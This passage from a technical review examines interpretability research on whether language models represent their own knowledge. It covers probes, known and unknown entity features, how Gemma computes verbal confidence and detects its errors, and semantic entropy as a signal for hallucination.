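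The researcher controlled for only one alternative explanation, length. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected how hard a task looked, for example from its topic or constraints, could also score well. Such a probe would fail the difficulty test, and the study does not show whether its own probe would. The study also covers only one model, so it is unclear how general the result is.

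### Features that respond to known and unknown names

A probe looks for a property that the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders work the other way round. They learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states, so that a few of these directions, added together, approximately rebuild any given state:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a direction, b is a fixed vector, and most of the activation values a are zero for any one state. The directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate them.

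In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched such dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, and for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each one, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. In the hidden state at the last token of each name, they found some features that were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones.

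The features work across all four entity types. One known-entity feature responds to "12 Angry Men", LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men", a made-up player called Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if they detect names the model hasn't learned about.

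#### Causal evidence

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma, before chat training, and used them to steer the chat version, which had learned to decline some questions. When they increased the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. They could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, after it had previously said it knew nothing about him. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

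Steering this strongly is crude, and its effects can be erratic. The researchers added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't recognize, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths parts of its output made no sense.

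In a more convincing experiment, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which shows that much of the model's normal refusal behaviour depends on that direction. The result doesn't rely on pushing the hidden state to an unusual value.

The features also affect how strongly these models look up the facts they have stored about a name. Certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to the name when the entity is known. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known entities, and increasing the known-entity feature raised it.

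Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew an entity. It tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities. Increasing the unknown-entity feature weakened this tendency for known entities, and increasing the known-entity feature strengthened it a little for unknown ones. The features thus have a small effect on what the model says about its own knowledge.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features influence each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities, and this determines whether the model answers a factual question or says that it doesn't know. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers as explaining that the model refuses by default, and that a question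 about something it knows activates features that inhibit the refusal. According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, the researchers could make the model state falsehoods about a fictional person, Michael Batkin, by activating its "known answer" features or by suppressing the features behind its refusals.

#### The errors these features produce

If Claude recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, the known-entity features can switch off the refusal, and the model then answers without the fact. Mistral's error about A. A. Milne fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism caused it. The error also belongs to the wider class of confident errors that arise from associations.

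Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions the model answers rather than refuses. They used the tokens between the question and the reply in a chat version of Gemma. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was most active on sentences saying, for example, that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or that police had not disclosed a man's condition.

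In these sentences, investigators or readers lack the information, so the feature seems to represent that something is unknown or undisclosed, regardless of who lacks it. The model may reuse this general representation for its own ignorance. But a question about an obscure song may also activate the feature just by resembling texts in which information is missing, and the feature would then represent nothing about the model.

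### Familiarity, partial information or direct access

The entity features resemble familiarity as Reder described it. They respond to a name even when no question is asked. For example, "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men" activates the known-entity feature. The state at the last token of a name also can't depend on later tokens. If a question names a person and then asks for either a birth year or a shoe size, the feature must have the same value at the name in both cases, although the model may know one fact and not the other.

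Spelling also has a large effect. The unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan", though most readers would recognize the name and the model has learned a good deal about Michael Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues excluded entities for which the model got only one fact right, cases where the name is likely to be familiar but the knowledge patchy. This made the search cleaner, but familiarity and knowledge mostly agree for the remaining entities, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

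Familiarity could also explain much of the correctness probes' success. The birth-year questions differ mainly in the person named, and the city questions only in the city. A question about Olympic medals combines a sport, an event and a year, each of which may be familiar on its own. The probes did worse on these questions, as expected if they relied on how familiar the separate terms were, although the medal questions may be harder to predict for other reasons.

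Some of the results for P(IK) fit Koriat's explanation better. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had never trained it on questions with sources. The article made the answer available without changing the wording of the question.

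Hints for word problems had a similar effect. P(IK) rose as the model saw more of a correct hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), though less than correct ones did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. Koriat's participants were also more confident when relevant but wrong material came to mind. The comparison is loose, because the model was given the hints, while the participants recalled the material from memory.

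The idea of direct access is hard to apply to a language model. A model stores facts in its weights, and a layer can't inspect another layer's weights. It can only respond to the hidden states that earlier layers produced. So a model could detect that it has stored a fact only if some computation had already used the weights that store it, and direct access is then difficult to distinguish from partial retrieval.

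Where researchers read the signal probably matters. At the last token of a name, the model can have processed little more than the name and the words before it. At the end of the question, especially in the late layers, it is already computing the first token of its answer. A probe at layer 76 of 80 could therefore measure how far one candidate answer stands out from the others, which is close to Koriat's idea that confidence depends on what comes to mind. Unlike people in Hart's experiments, who had already tried and failed to recall the answer, the model has made no earlier attempt, because the signal and the start of its answer come from the same calculation.

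### Evidence that would go beyond familiarity

The most direct experiment would compare questions about the same person or thing. A model might correctly give the title of Milne's most famous book but not his birth year. If a signal at the end of the question is higher for the fact the model gets right, the name's familiarity can't explain the difference. The experimenter would also have to ensure that the two kinds of fact are equally hard in general, perhaps by choosing pairs where a second model shows the opposite pattern. Kadavath and colleagues compared models A and B across whole sets of questions, without holding the person or subject constant.

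Another approach is to change familiarity without changing knowledge, as Reder and Ritter did with arithmetic. An experimenter could further train a model on texts that mention an invented player hundreds of times but never say where he was born. If a signal then rises for questions about his birthplace while the model's accuracy stays at zero, the signal is measuring familiarity.

A prompt could also state one fact about an unknown player and then ask either for that fact or for another one. The name is equally familiar in both cases, so a signal should differ between them only if it depends on whether the answer is available. The rodeo example shows that P(IK) can respond to an answer in the text, but the article also repeatedly mentions the rodeo hall of fame. A fairer comparison would use an article of the same length on the same subject with the answer left out.

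These experiments would still leave open whether the signal depends on retrieving the fact. To help settle this, an experimenter could block attention from the end of the question to the name, while leaving the known-entity feature at the name active. If the signal at the end of the question stayed high, it would have to come from something other than the retrieved fact, such as the wording of the rest of the question. If it fell along with the model's accuracy, it might depend on retrieving the answer, or it might depend on the known-entity feature, which reaches the end of the question by the same route. To separate these two explanations, the experimenter would have to block only the attention heads that carry the fact, and check that a probe at the end of the question could still detect that the name was familiar.

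## Judging an answer already written

Once Mistral 7B has written that Yokozuna was born in 1972, the year becomes part of its input. A retrospective signal can therefore distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which no prospective signal can do.

At temperature zero the question already determines the answer, so strictly the answer adds no information, but the model can do more computation after reading it. At the end of the question the model must produce a year for Yokozuna, whereas after "1972" it only has to assess whether that year fits. The second task may be easier, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. At higher temperatures the answer also adds information, because it depends on a random draw.

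The P(True) estimate of Kadavath and colleagues comes from asking a model whether a proposed answer is true. More recent work looks for where inside the model such judgements form.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model with 62 layers. They all work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

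Gemma answered trivia questions and got about 77% right. It then received each question and its own answer in a new prompt, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase begins with a different token, so the probabilities at the last token of the prompt determine the rating. The ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71.

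Gemma might work out a rating only at the end of the prompt, when it has to give one, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it has read it, store the result, and retrieve it later. The post-answer token is a line break that comes before the request for a rating, so the state there can't depend on the request. But the prompt opens by telling Gemma that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which could hint that an evaluation is coming.

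#### Steering, patching and swapping

To build a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects Gemma's confidence and not whether the answer was right. Adding the direction at the post-answer token raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt also worked, but its effect peaked in layers 30 to 35.

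The added vectors were 6% or 15% as long as the hidden state, which is much weaker steering than Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma 2. The paper says that its interventions stayed within the natural range of hidden states. This isn't quite true at the stronger setting, where the steered states were less similar to the originals than the states for two different questions usually are to each other. But the same intervention at the next token moved the state about as far and had no effect on the ratings, so disturbance alone can't explain the result.

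In a patching experiment, researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state only at the post-answer token in a single layer. At layer 25, this recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the state at the next token recovered nothing. In a separate test, replacing the post-answer state with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

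Kumaran and colleagues also copied the post-answer state from one question into the run on another. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and a state from a high-rated answer raised the rating of a low-rated one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect. They conclude that the state carries confidence, not just content that goes along with it.

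The swaps rule out content specific to one question, because the copied state came from a different question. But low-rated answers may also share more general content. A state that meant "this subject is obscure" or "this answer doesn't fit the question" would lower the rating of any answer it was copied to.

#### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between tokens. Stopping the last token of the prompt from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition, so the last token doesn't seem to compute the rating directly from the answer. Blocking its attention to the post-answer token also had no effect at first, but the more than a hundred tokens in between could have relayed the information.

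The same block changed about 21% of ratings, mostly in layers 30 to 36, when a much shorter prompt asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the post-answer token from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the post-answer token, then to the last token, which produces the rating.

In the long prompt, hiding the answer's last token from every later token changed half of the ratings, while hiding it from all of them except the post-answer token changed 20%. The post-answer token can therefore relay much of the information, but the remaining changes suggest that some of it normally reaches the rating another way. The model might also evaluate the answer at some of the instruction tokens, which come after the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as the dominant mechanism but not the only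 one.

#### Two places where interventions did nothing

Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. If its rating were a readout of these probabilities, changing the state at the colon should change the rating. Steering, patching and averaging that state had no effect. Answers usually have a few tokens and the colon produces only the first, but steering at the first answer token had no effect either. These null results support the researchers' view that the rating comes from a later evaluation. They aren't conclusive, since Gemma could carry the same information along several routes.

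The other place is the token right after the post-answer token. A probe there could predict both the rating and the answer's correctness, but no intervention at this token had any effect. The information probably reaches it through attention to earlier tokens, and later tokens don't seem to get it from there.

The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for numerical ratings, and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small, a Mistral AI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, showed most of the same pattern. But averaging out its post-answer state did not disrupt its ratings, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information. The Qwen and Magistral results are particularly useful because Google did not develop those models.

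### Log-probability and the 38% figure

A model's stated confidence might simply reflect the probabilities it assigned to its own words. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the mean, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, while the post-answer state explained 38%.

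The main text reads as if 38% were everything the state explains, but the appendix defines it as the gain from adding the state to the log-probabilities:

R²(state and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities)

R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains. The state and the log-probabilities together would then explain about 48%. Yet elsewhere in the paper the state alone has an R² of about 0.75, and adding six more numbers to a good predictor should not lower its R² to 0.48. The subtraction therefore can't account for the difference.

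The fitting method probably explains why the 38% and 0.75 results disagree. Each state has 5,376 numbers and the researchers had 3,000 questions, so a regression will fit chance patterns unless a penalty keeps its weights small. The researchers fixed this penalty at 1 in the analysis that gave 38%, but in the analysis that gave 0.75 they chose the value that worked best at the token before the answer. If this difference is the reason, 38% is too low, and the state's advantage over log-probability is larger than the paper's headline comparison suggests.

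However, the 38% comes from a probe at layer 40, while interventions at the post-answer token worked best in layers 21 to 26. The last token of the prompt reads from the post-answer token mainly in layers 30 to 36, so it may never use some of the information the probe finds at layer 40.

A rating that differs from log-probability isn't necessarily a better judgement. The mean log-probability of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings at 0.71. Log-probability also depends on wording. If a model splits its probability between "UK" and "United Kingdom", each gets a lower probability, even if the model is certain of the country. Some of the gap between ratings and log-probabilities could therefore arise because log-probability is a noisy measure of the evidence for an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the comparison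 method can change which of the two looks better, even for the same answers.

### Noticing and correcting mistakes

In the April 2026 sequel, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the post-answer state also helps a model notice its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated its confidence. It then saw each question again with its answer and judged whether the answer was correct (Y or N). Finally, it could answer again.

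Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Psychologists summarise such results with d′ ("d-prime"), which converts both percentages into standard deviations of a normal distribution and subtracts the second from the first. A d′ of zero would mean that Gemma endorsed right and wrong answers equally often. The rounded percentages give about 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.58, and the paper reports 1.67. Gemma's second answers were right 79.2% of the time, an improvement of 3.7 percentage points.

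One comparison covers only Gemma's wrong answers, where a "no" means that the model caught its mistake. Log-probability did not predict which mistakes Gemma would catch (AUROC 0.481). Gemma's stated confidence predicted this better (0.737), and a probe on the post-answer state predicted it best (0.958). The paper's other analyses give somewhat different values, such as 0.530 for log-probability and 0.892 for the probe, but the same order.

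These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether an answer is right, since every answer in the comparison is wrong. The probe also has an advantage over stated confidence because it uses a state from the run that then produces the verdict, whereas Gemma stated its confidence in an earlier run with a different prompt. In the March study, ratings of the same answers from two different prompts correlated at only 0.63.

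Even so, the probe shows that Gemma's verdict is largely determined before the model processes the request for one. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the eventual verdict, which Kumaran and colleagues measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N.

#### Which mistakes Gemma can correct

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Across 856 such changes, a combination of log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than guessing at predicting which would succeed (AUROC 0.475). A probe on the post-answer state reached 0.614, slightly above chance.

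The same effect appeared in Qwen (0.679, against 0.575 for the other signals). It was much larger when Gemma had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (0.862 against 0.512). But that task has only three possible answers, so a model that abandons a wrong answer has only two left to choose from.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the state contains information about whether Gemma knows enough to fix its mistake. It may instead reflect how hard the question is for Gemma. The probe still helped when they controlled for difficulty using the success rate over 20 random draws. However, the AUROC in this analysis was already 0.915 without the probe, so the analysis must have covered far more than the 856 difficult cases, probably including the many right answers that Gemma kept. The result doesn't show that the 0.614 would hold up under the same control.

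The researchers also report that the direction that predicts the verdict is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts the success rate, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.) They take this to show that the error signal is independent of question difficulty, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two quite different directions can give similar predictions. For example, in the same paper, a verdict probe trained on the sentence task had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the one trained on trivia, yet it predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934.

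#### The state is sufficient but not necessary

On 1,000 questions, corrupting the answer's tokens reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. The state is therefore sufficient for most of Gemma's error detection in this setting.

Replacing the post-answer state with an average had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Removing the state at the last answer token in layer 27 gave a d′ of 0.82, and removing both states gave 0.31. The pattern was the same in Qwen. The researchers prefer to study the post-answer token because the last answer token holds both the answer and any evaluation of it, and an intervention there can't separate the two.

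### Answers the model did not write

A hidden state depends only on the model and the text, so the state after "1972" is the same whether the model generated the answer or a researcher typed it. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this when they paste answers into a new prompt.

For the same reason, the state can't record that the model wrote the answer. It can reflect authorship only through clues in the text, such as the label "Your answer", or through the answer's resemblance to what the model would have said.

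The sequel also tested Gemma on wrong answers it had not written. For each of 1,929 trivia questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, a related but clearly wrong answer, and an unrelated one. The prompt called each of them "the candidate's answer". The table shows how often Gemma endorsed each kind.

| Wrong answer | Endorsed by Gemma | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
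| Supplied, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Supplied, related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Supplied, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's own wrong answers come from questions it got wrong, while the supplied wrong answers mostly went with questions it had answered correctly. With a supplied answer, it usually knew the right answer and could compare the two. The results therefore don't show that Gemma is more lenient towards its own mistakes. This also explains why its second answers were right 83% to 89% of the time when it rejected a supplied answer. A probe predicted well whether these second answers would be right (AUROC 0.813 to 0.859), but it may mostly have detected whether Gemma already knew the answer.

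The experiment also included Gemma's own answers, apparently under the same label, "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers in this experiment, compared with 68% in the main experiment, where the label was "Your answer". The difference might be due to the label or to the smaller set of questions.

A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong answers supplied to it, with an AUROC of 0.84. Gemma therefore seems to use much the same signal for both, as one would expect if the signal measures how well an answer fits a question.

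### Is this second-order confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models "spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture". Part of this is well supported. Gemma can judge an answer wrong even after assigning it the highest probability, and log-probability barely predicts when this will happen. A purely first-order system could not behave this way.

But the researchers compare only first-order and second-order models. The postdecisional model of Fleming and Daw, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice, also detects errors. It naturally describes a language model that reads its own answer and processes the question again. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) find support for something similar in people. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of research on confidence and error monitoring, they conclude that both depend on further processing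 after a decision, within the systems that made it. A language model likewise uses the same layers to write an answer and to evaluate it.

A second-order model doesn't need a separate monitor. Fleming and Daw allow the confidence variable to depend on the same neural activity as the choice, at a later time. The relationship between the two variables matters more, and results for wrong answers bear on it. In the postdecisional model, confidence draws on both the evidence behind the choice and new evidence. If the new evidence is equally noisy, the two variables should have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, at a given stimulus strength. Strong evidence for a wrong answer should therefore make the mistake harder to notice.

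Gemma didn't show this. Among its wrong answers, log-probability had a correlation of only 0.02 with the probe's score. If log-probability is a good measure of the evidence behind an answer, this result counts against the postdecisional model. It fits a second-order model only if that model's two variables share very little noise, which would be surprising when the same network computes both. But log-probability may be a poor measure of that evidence, in which case the result supports neither model.

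Neither study tests the prediction unique to the second-order model, that making a choice changes confidence. The March paper cites earlier work, led by the same researcher, in which language models became overconfident in an answer because they had chosen it. Under the second-order model, some increase in confidence is reasonable. To distinguish a reasonable increase from a bias, an experimenter would have to know how much weight the language model's choice deserved.

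#### Whether the signal is about the model

Almost all of these results are consistent with an internal state that means "this answer fits the question". That content is first-order, even if the state is partly independent of the process that produced the answer.

The best reply comes from Fleming and Daw, who argue that evaluating one's own decision is the same computation as evaluating another person's. On this view, a signal for self-evaluation should also work on answers supplied to the model, so the finding that Gemma's does is not evidence against self-evaluation.

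Judging other people's answers doesn't rule out self-evaluation, as this reply says. But in Fleming and Daw's model, the judgement is about the decider because it uses an estimate of the decider's reliability. Neither study shows that the post-answer state contains an estimate of Gemma's reliability.

The best evidence for something more is that the state predicts which mistakes Gemma can correct, since whether Gemma can find a better answer is a fact about Gemma. But the state might predict this because it already favours an alternative, such as 1966. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something like this when they say the evaluation also provides evidence about the right answer. An experimenter could try to decode the eventual second answer from the state, remove that information, and check whether the state still predicts success. If it didn't, the signal would be about birth years rather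 than Gemma's ability.

### What a model gains by answering first

People usually judge their performance more accurately after they respond than before. In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) asked participants to decide whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Participants rated their confidence before they saw the word, after they saw it but before they decided, or after they decided. Confidence was related to accuracy in all three conditions, but most closely when participants rated it after deciding. Fleming and Daw count the difference between the last two conditions as support for their second-order model, because those conditions differ only in whether participants had already decided.

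Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, tested 26 participants on a visual task. Changes in a person's confidence followed their accuracy when they gave ratings afterwards, but not significantly when they gave them beforehand. However, participants gave the early ratings before they saw the stimulus, so they had little to base them on. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, note evidence that the two kinds of judgement rely on different cues.

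A language model's prospective signal can draw on the whole question, which the model has already read. Waiting until the model has answered seems to help only a little in predicting whether its first answer is right. The prospective probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia. In the two studies by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74, and its log-probabilities 0.75 to 0.76. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and neither of Gemma's figures comes from a probe. A direct comparison would require training probes for correctness before and after the answer, in the same model and on the same questions.

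The March study compared the two positions for Gemma's ratings, and the R² rose from about 0.2 at the token before the answer to about 0.75 at the post-answer token. Much of what determines the rating therefore appears only after the answer is written, though this doesn't show that the added information makes the rating more accurate.

The clearer gain is that a retrospective signal can count against a particular answer, and the model can act on it by trying again.

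A retrospective signal may also contain much of the same information as a prospective one. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answers that Qwen was judging, its d′ fell from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors remained without access to the answers. They think Qwen could estimate how likely it was to be wrong from the question alone. The same corruption removed almost all error detection in Gemma, but Gemma also became inclined to reject every answer, so this result doesn't show how much of its judgement came from the question.

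## Predicting how much a model's answers would vary

To train their probes, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had to know which answers were right. A researcher can instead ask a model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. This needs no answer key, and the result describes the model rather than a fact about the world such as Yokozuna's birth year.

### Semantic entropy

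Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a different one, although the question is identical each time. Their method has three steps:

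1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer entails another, and two answers belong together if each entails the other.
3. Take the share p of the answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model answers the question about Yokozuna ten times, giving 1972 four times, 1966 three times, 1968 twice and 1970 once. Answers that give the same year are grouped together, so "1972" and "He was born in 1972" count as the same answer. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230, about 1.28. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of log 10, about 2.30, even if they all gave the same year.

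The grouping can be too strict. If one of the three answers for 1966 were "October 1966", it would entail "1966" but "1966" would not entail it, so it would form its own group and the entropy would rise to 1.47. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which the question asked for the launch date of a television service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

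Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model answers 1972 with probability 0.9 and one other year with probability 0.1, the true entropy is about 0.33, but ten sampled answers will all agree about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) treats the ten answers as evidence about an unknown distribution and also uses the probabilities the model gave each answer. The resulting estimate needed 59% as many samples to detect errors equally well.

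Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state 0.687.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just because they mention different facts. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

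### Probes trained on semantic entropy

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer by five to ten. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They also had the model answer once at temperature zero and recorded its hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. They trained each probe to predict the label from one of these hidden states, which didn't require anyone to grade the answers.

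The experiments covered questions on trivia, biomedicine and general knowledge, and models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used the model's internal state from before it answered.

At least one of the high values, for Llama 2 7B on biomedical questions, has a simple explanation, which Kossen and colleagues noticed. Many of these questions call for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for answers to vary. The model was not very accurate on the biomedical questions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the yes-or-no ones.

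They also tested whether the probe follows a change in semantic entropy. When they put a passage containing the answer before each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on the wording of the question. But they did not try passages without the answer, so the probe might have responded merely to the presence of a relevant passage.

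#### Familiar and new tasks

Semantic entropy is useful in practice only if it helps to predict errors, so the researchers compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which they trained on whether the model's answer was right. When the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, neither kind was clearly better. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy probes did better in most layers and on three of the four collections. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probes to 0.020 in favour of the accuracy probes, depending on the model and answer length.

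On datasets the probes were not trained on, the semantic entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. An accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model is good at, which doesn't help with new ones. Semantic entropy may also be easier to find in hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and on imperfect marking.

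#### Later studies

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but later work supports the finding that accuracy probes transfer badly. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a probe for correctness fell from an AUROC of 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on new data. A probe that used the entropy of the model's attention started at the same level and fell only to 0.74. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested correctness probes on a model that writes long chains of reasoning. The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic to mathematics.

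The advantage of semantic entropy probes has less independent support. *SEReDeEP* (2025) extends them to models that answer from retrieved documents, but it relies on earlier papers for its claim that the probes lose only about 10% of precision compared with sampling.

Hidden states may also add little to what a researcher can learn from the output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) applied a probe before the model answered to predict which groups of physics problems would make it sensitive to misleading shortcuts. A predictor based on entropy had an AUROC of 0.727, and the probe's was 0.033 higher, but with only 135 groups the difference could easily be chance. The study did not try to predict semantic entropy, so it is only indirect evidence about Kossen's probes.

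Kossen and colleagues' probes still worked on longer answers, which were full sentences of about 100 characters. Passages with many claims are harder, since a single number can't identify which claim is doubtful. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that asking models about their own long answers worked poorly, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, and that probes on their internal states did better. Those probes detected hallucinated content directly, without estimating how much the answers would vary.

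### How much of this is guaranteed

A probe for semantic entropy is guaranteed some success, even if the model has no self-directed representation. This limits what the probe can reveal, though it might seem more likely than a correctness probe to reveal such a representation because it predicts a fact about the model. The final hidden state at the last token of the question determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, and therefore their entropy. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, that state determines the whole output distribution, and a probe that recovers its spread has found only what the model needs to answer.

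The guarantee has limits. Entropy isn't a weighted sum of the state's numbers, so a linear probe could fail even though the information is there. And the state determines the probabilities of the first token only. The entropy of a whole answer is

H(answer) = H(first token) + average H(remaining tokens, given the first)

The first term can be very small for birth years. In a model that splits numbers into digits, almost every answer begins with 1. If the ten answers about Yokozuna contained only the year, the first token would have an entropy of zero, and all of the 1.28 would come from later digits. The model computes the probabilities for each of those digits only after it has written the ones before it.

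In a sense, the model's states over the whole question already determine those probabilities, because anyone could run the rest of the calculation from them. But a weighted sum of a single state, read before the model generates its first token, might not approximate the result, so the success of Kossen's early probes needs explaining.

One explanation is that the model prepares its answer ahead of time. By the end of the question, its state might already favour several years, and a probe could easily detect the competition between them. Another is that the probe detects something that tends to accompany varied answers, such as an unfamiliar name or a question that isn't yes-or-no. Neither explanation requires the model to represent its own uncertainty.

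Kossen and colleagues did not compare their early probes with the entropy of the first token, so their results don't show how much of the probes' success goes beyond the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply directly to the probes that used the last token of the answer, which are the ones they compared with accuracy probes. After that token, the model's next step is to end the text, so the next-token probabilities don't indicate how much its answers would have varied.

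A stricter test would use only questions whose answers begin with the same token. If a probe still predicted semantic entropy, the first token's probabilities could not be the reason. The experimenter would still have to control for familiarity and difficulty before concluding that the state contains information about the model's own answers.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy, using ten openly available models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a small set of adjustable weights and a final linear output to each model, and trained both to predict the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. They then tested the predictions on topics left out of the training.

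Before training, the models' stated chances of being right, given as percentages, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this measurement used the linear output instead of the models' stated percentages. Stated percentages often miss information that a probe can extract, so some of the improvement probably comes from the change of method. Training a linear output on the unchanged models would have shown how much.

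The predictions tracked accuracy on some questions and output consistency on others. Output consistency is how concentrated the model's answers are on one option. The table gives correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. For the last two rows, the researchers put the linear output halfway through the network and retrained it.

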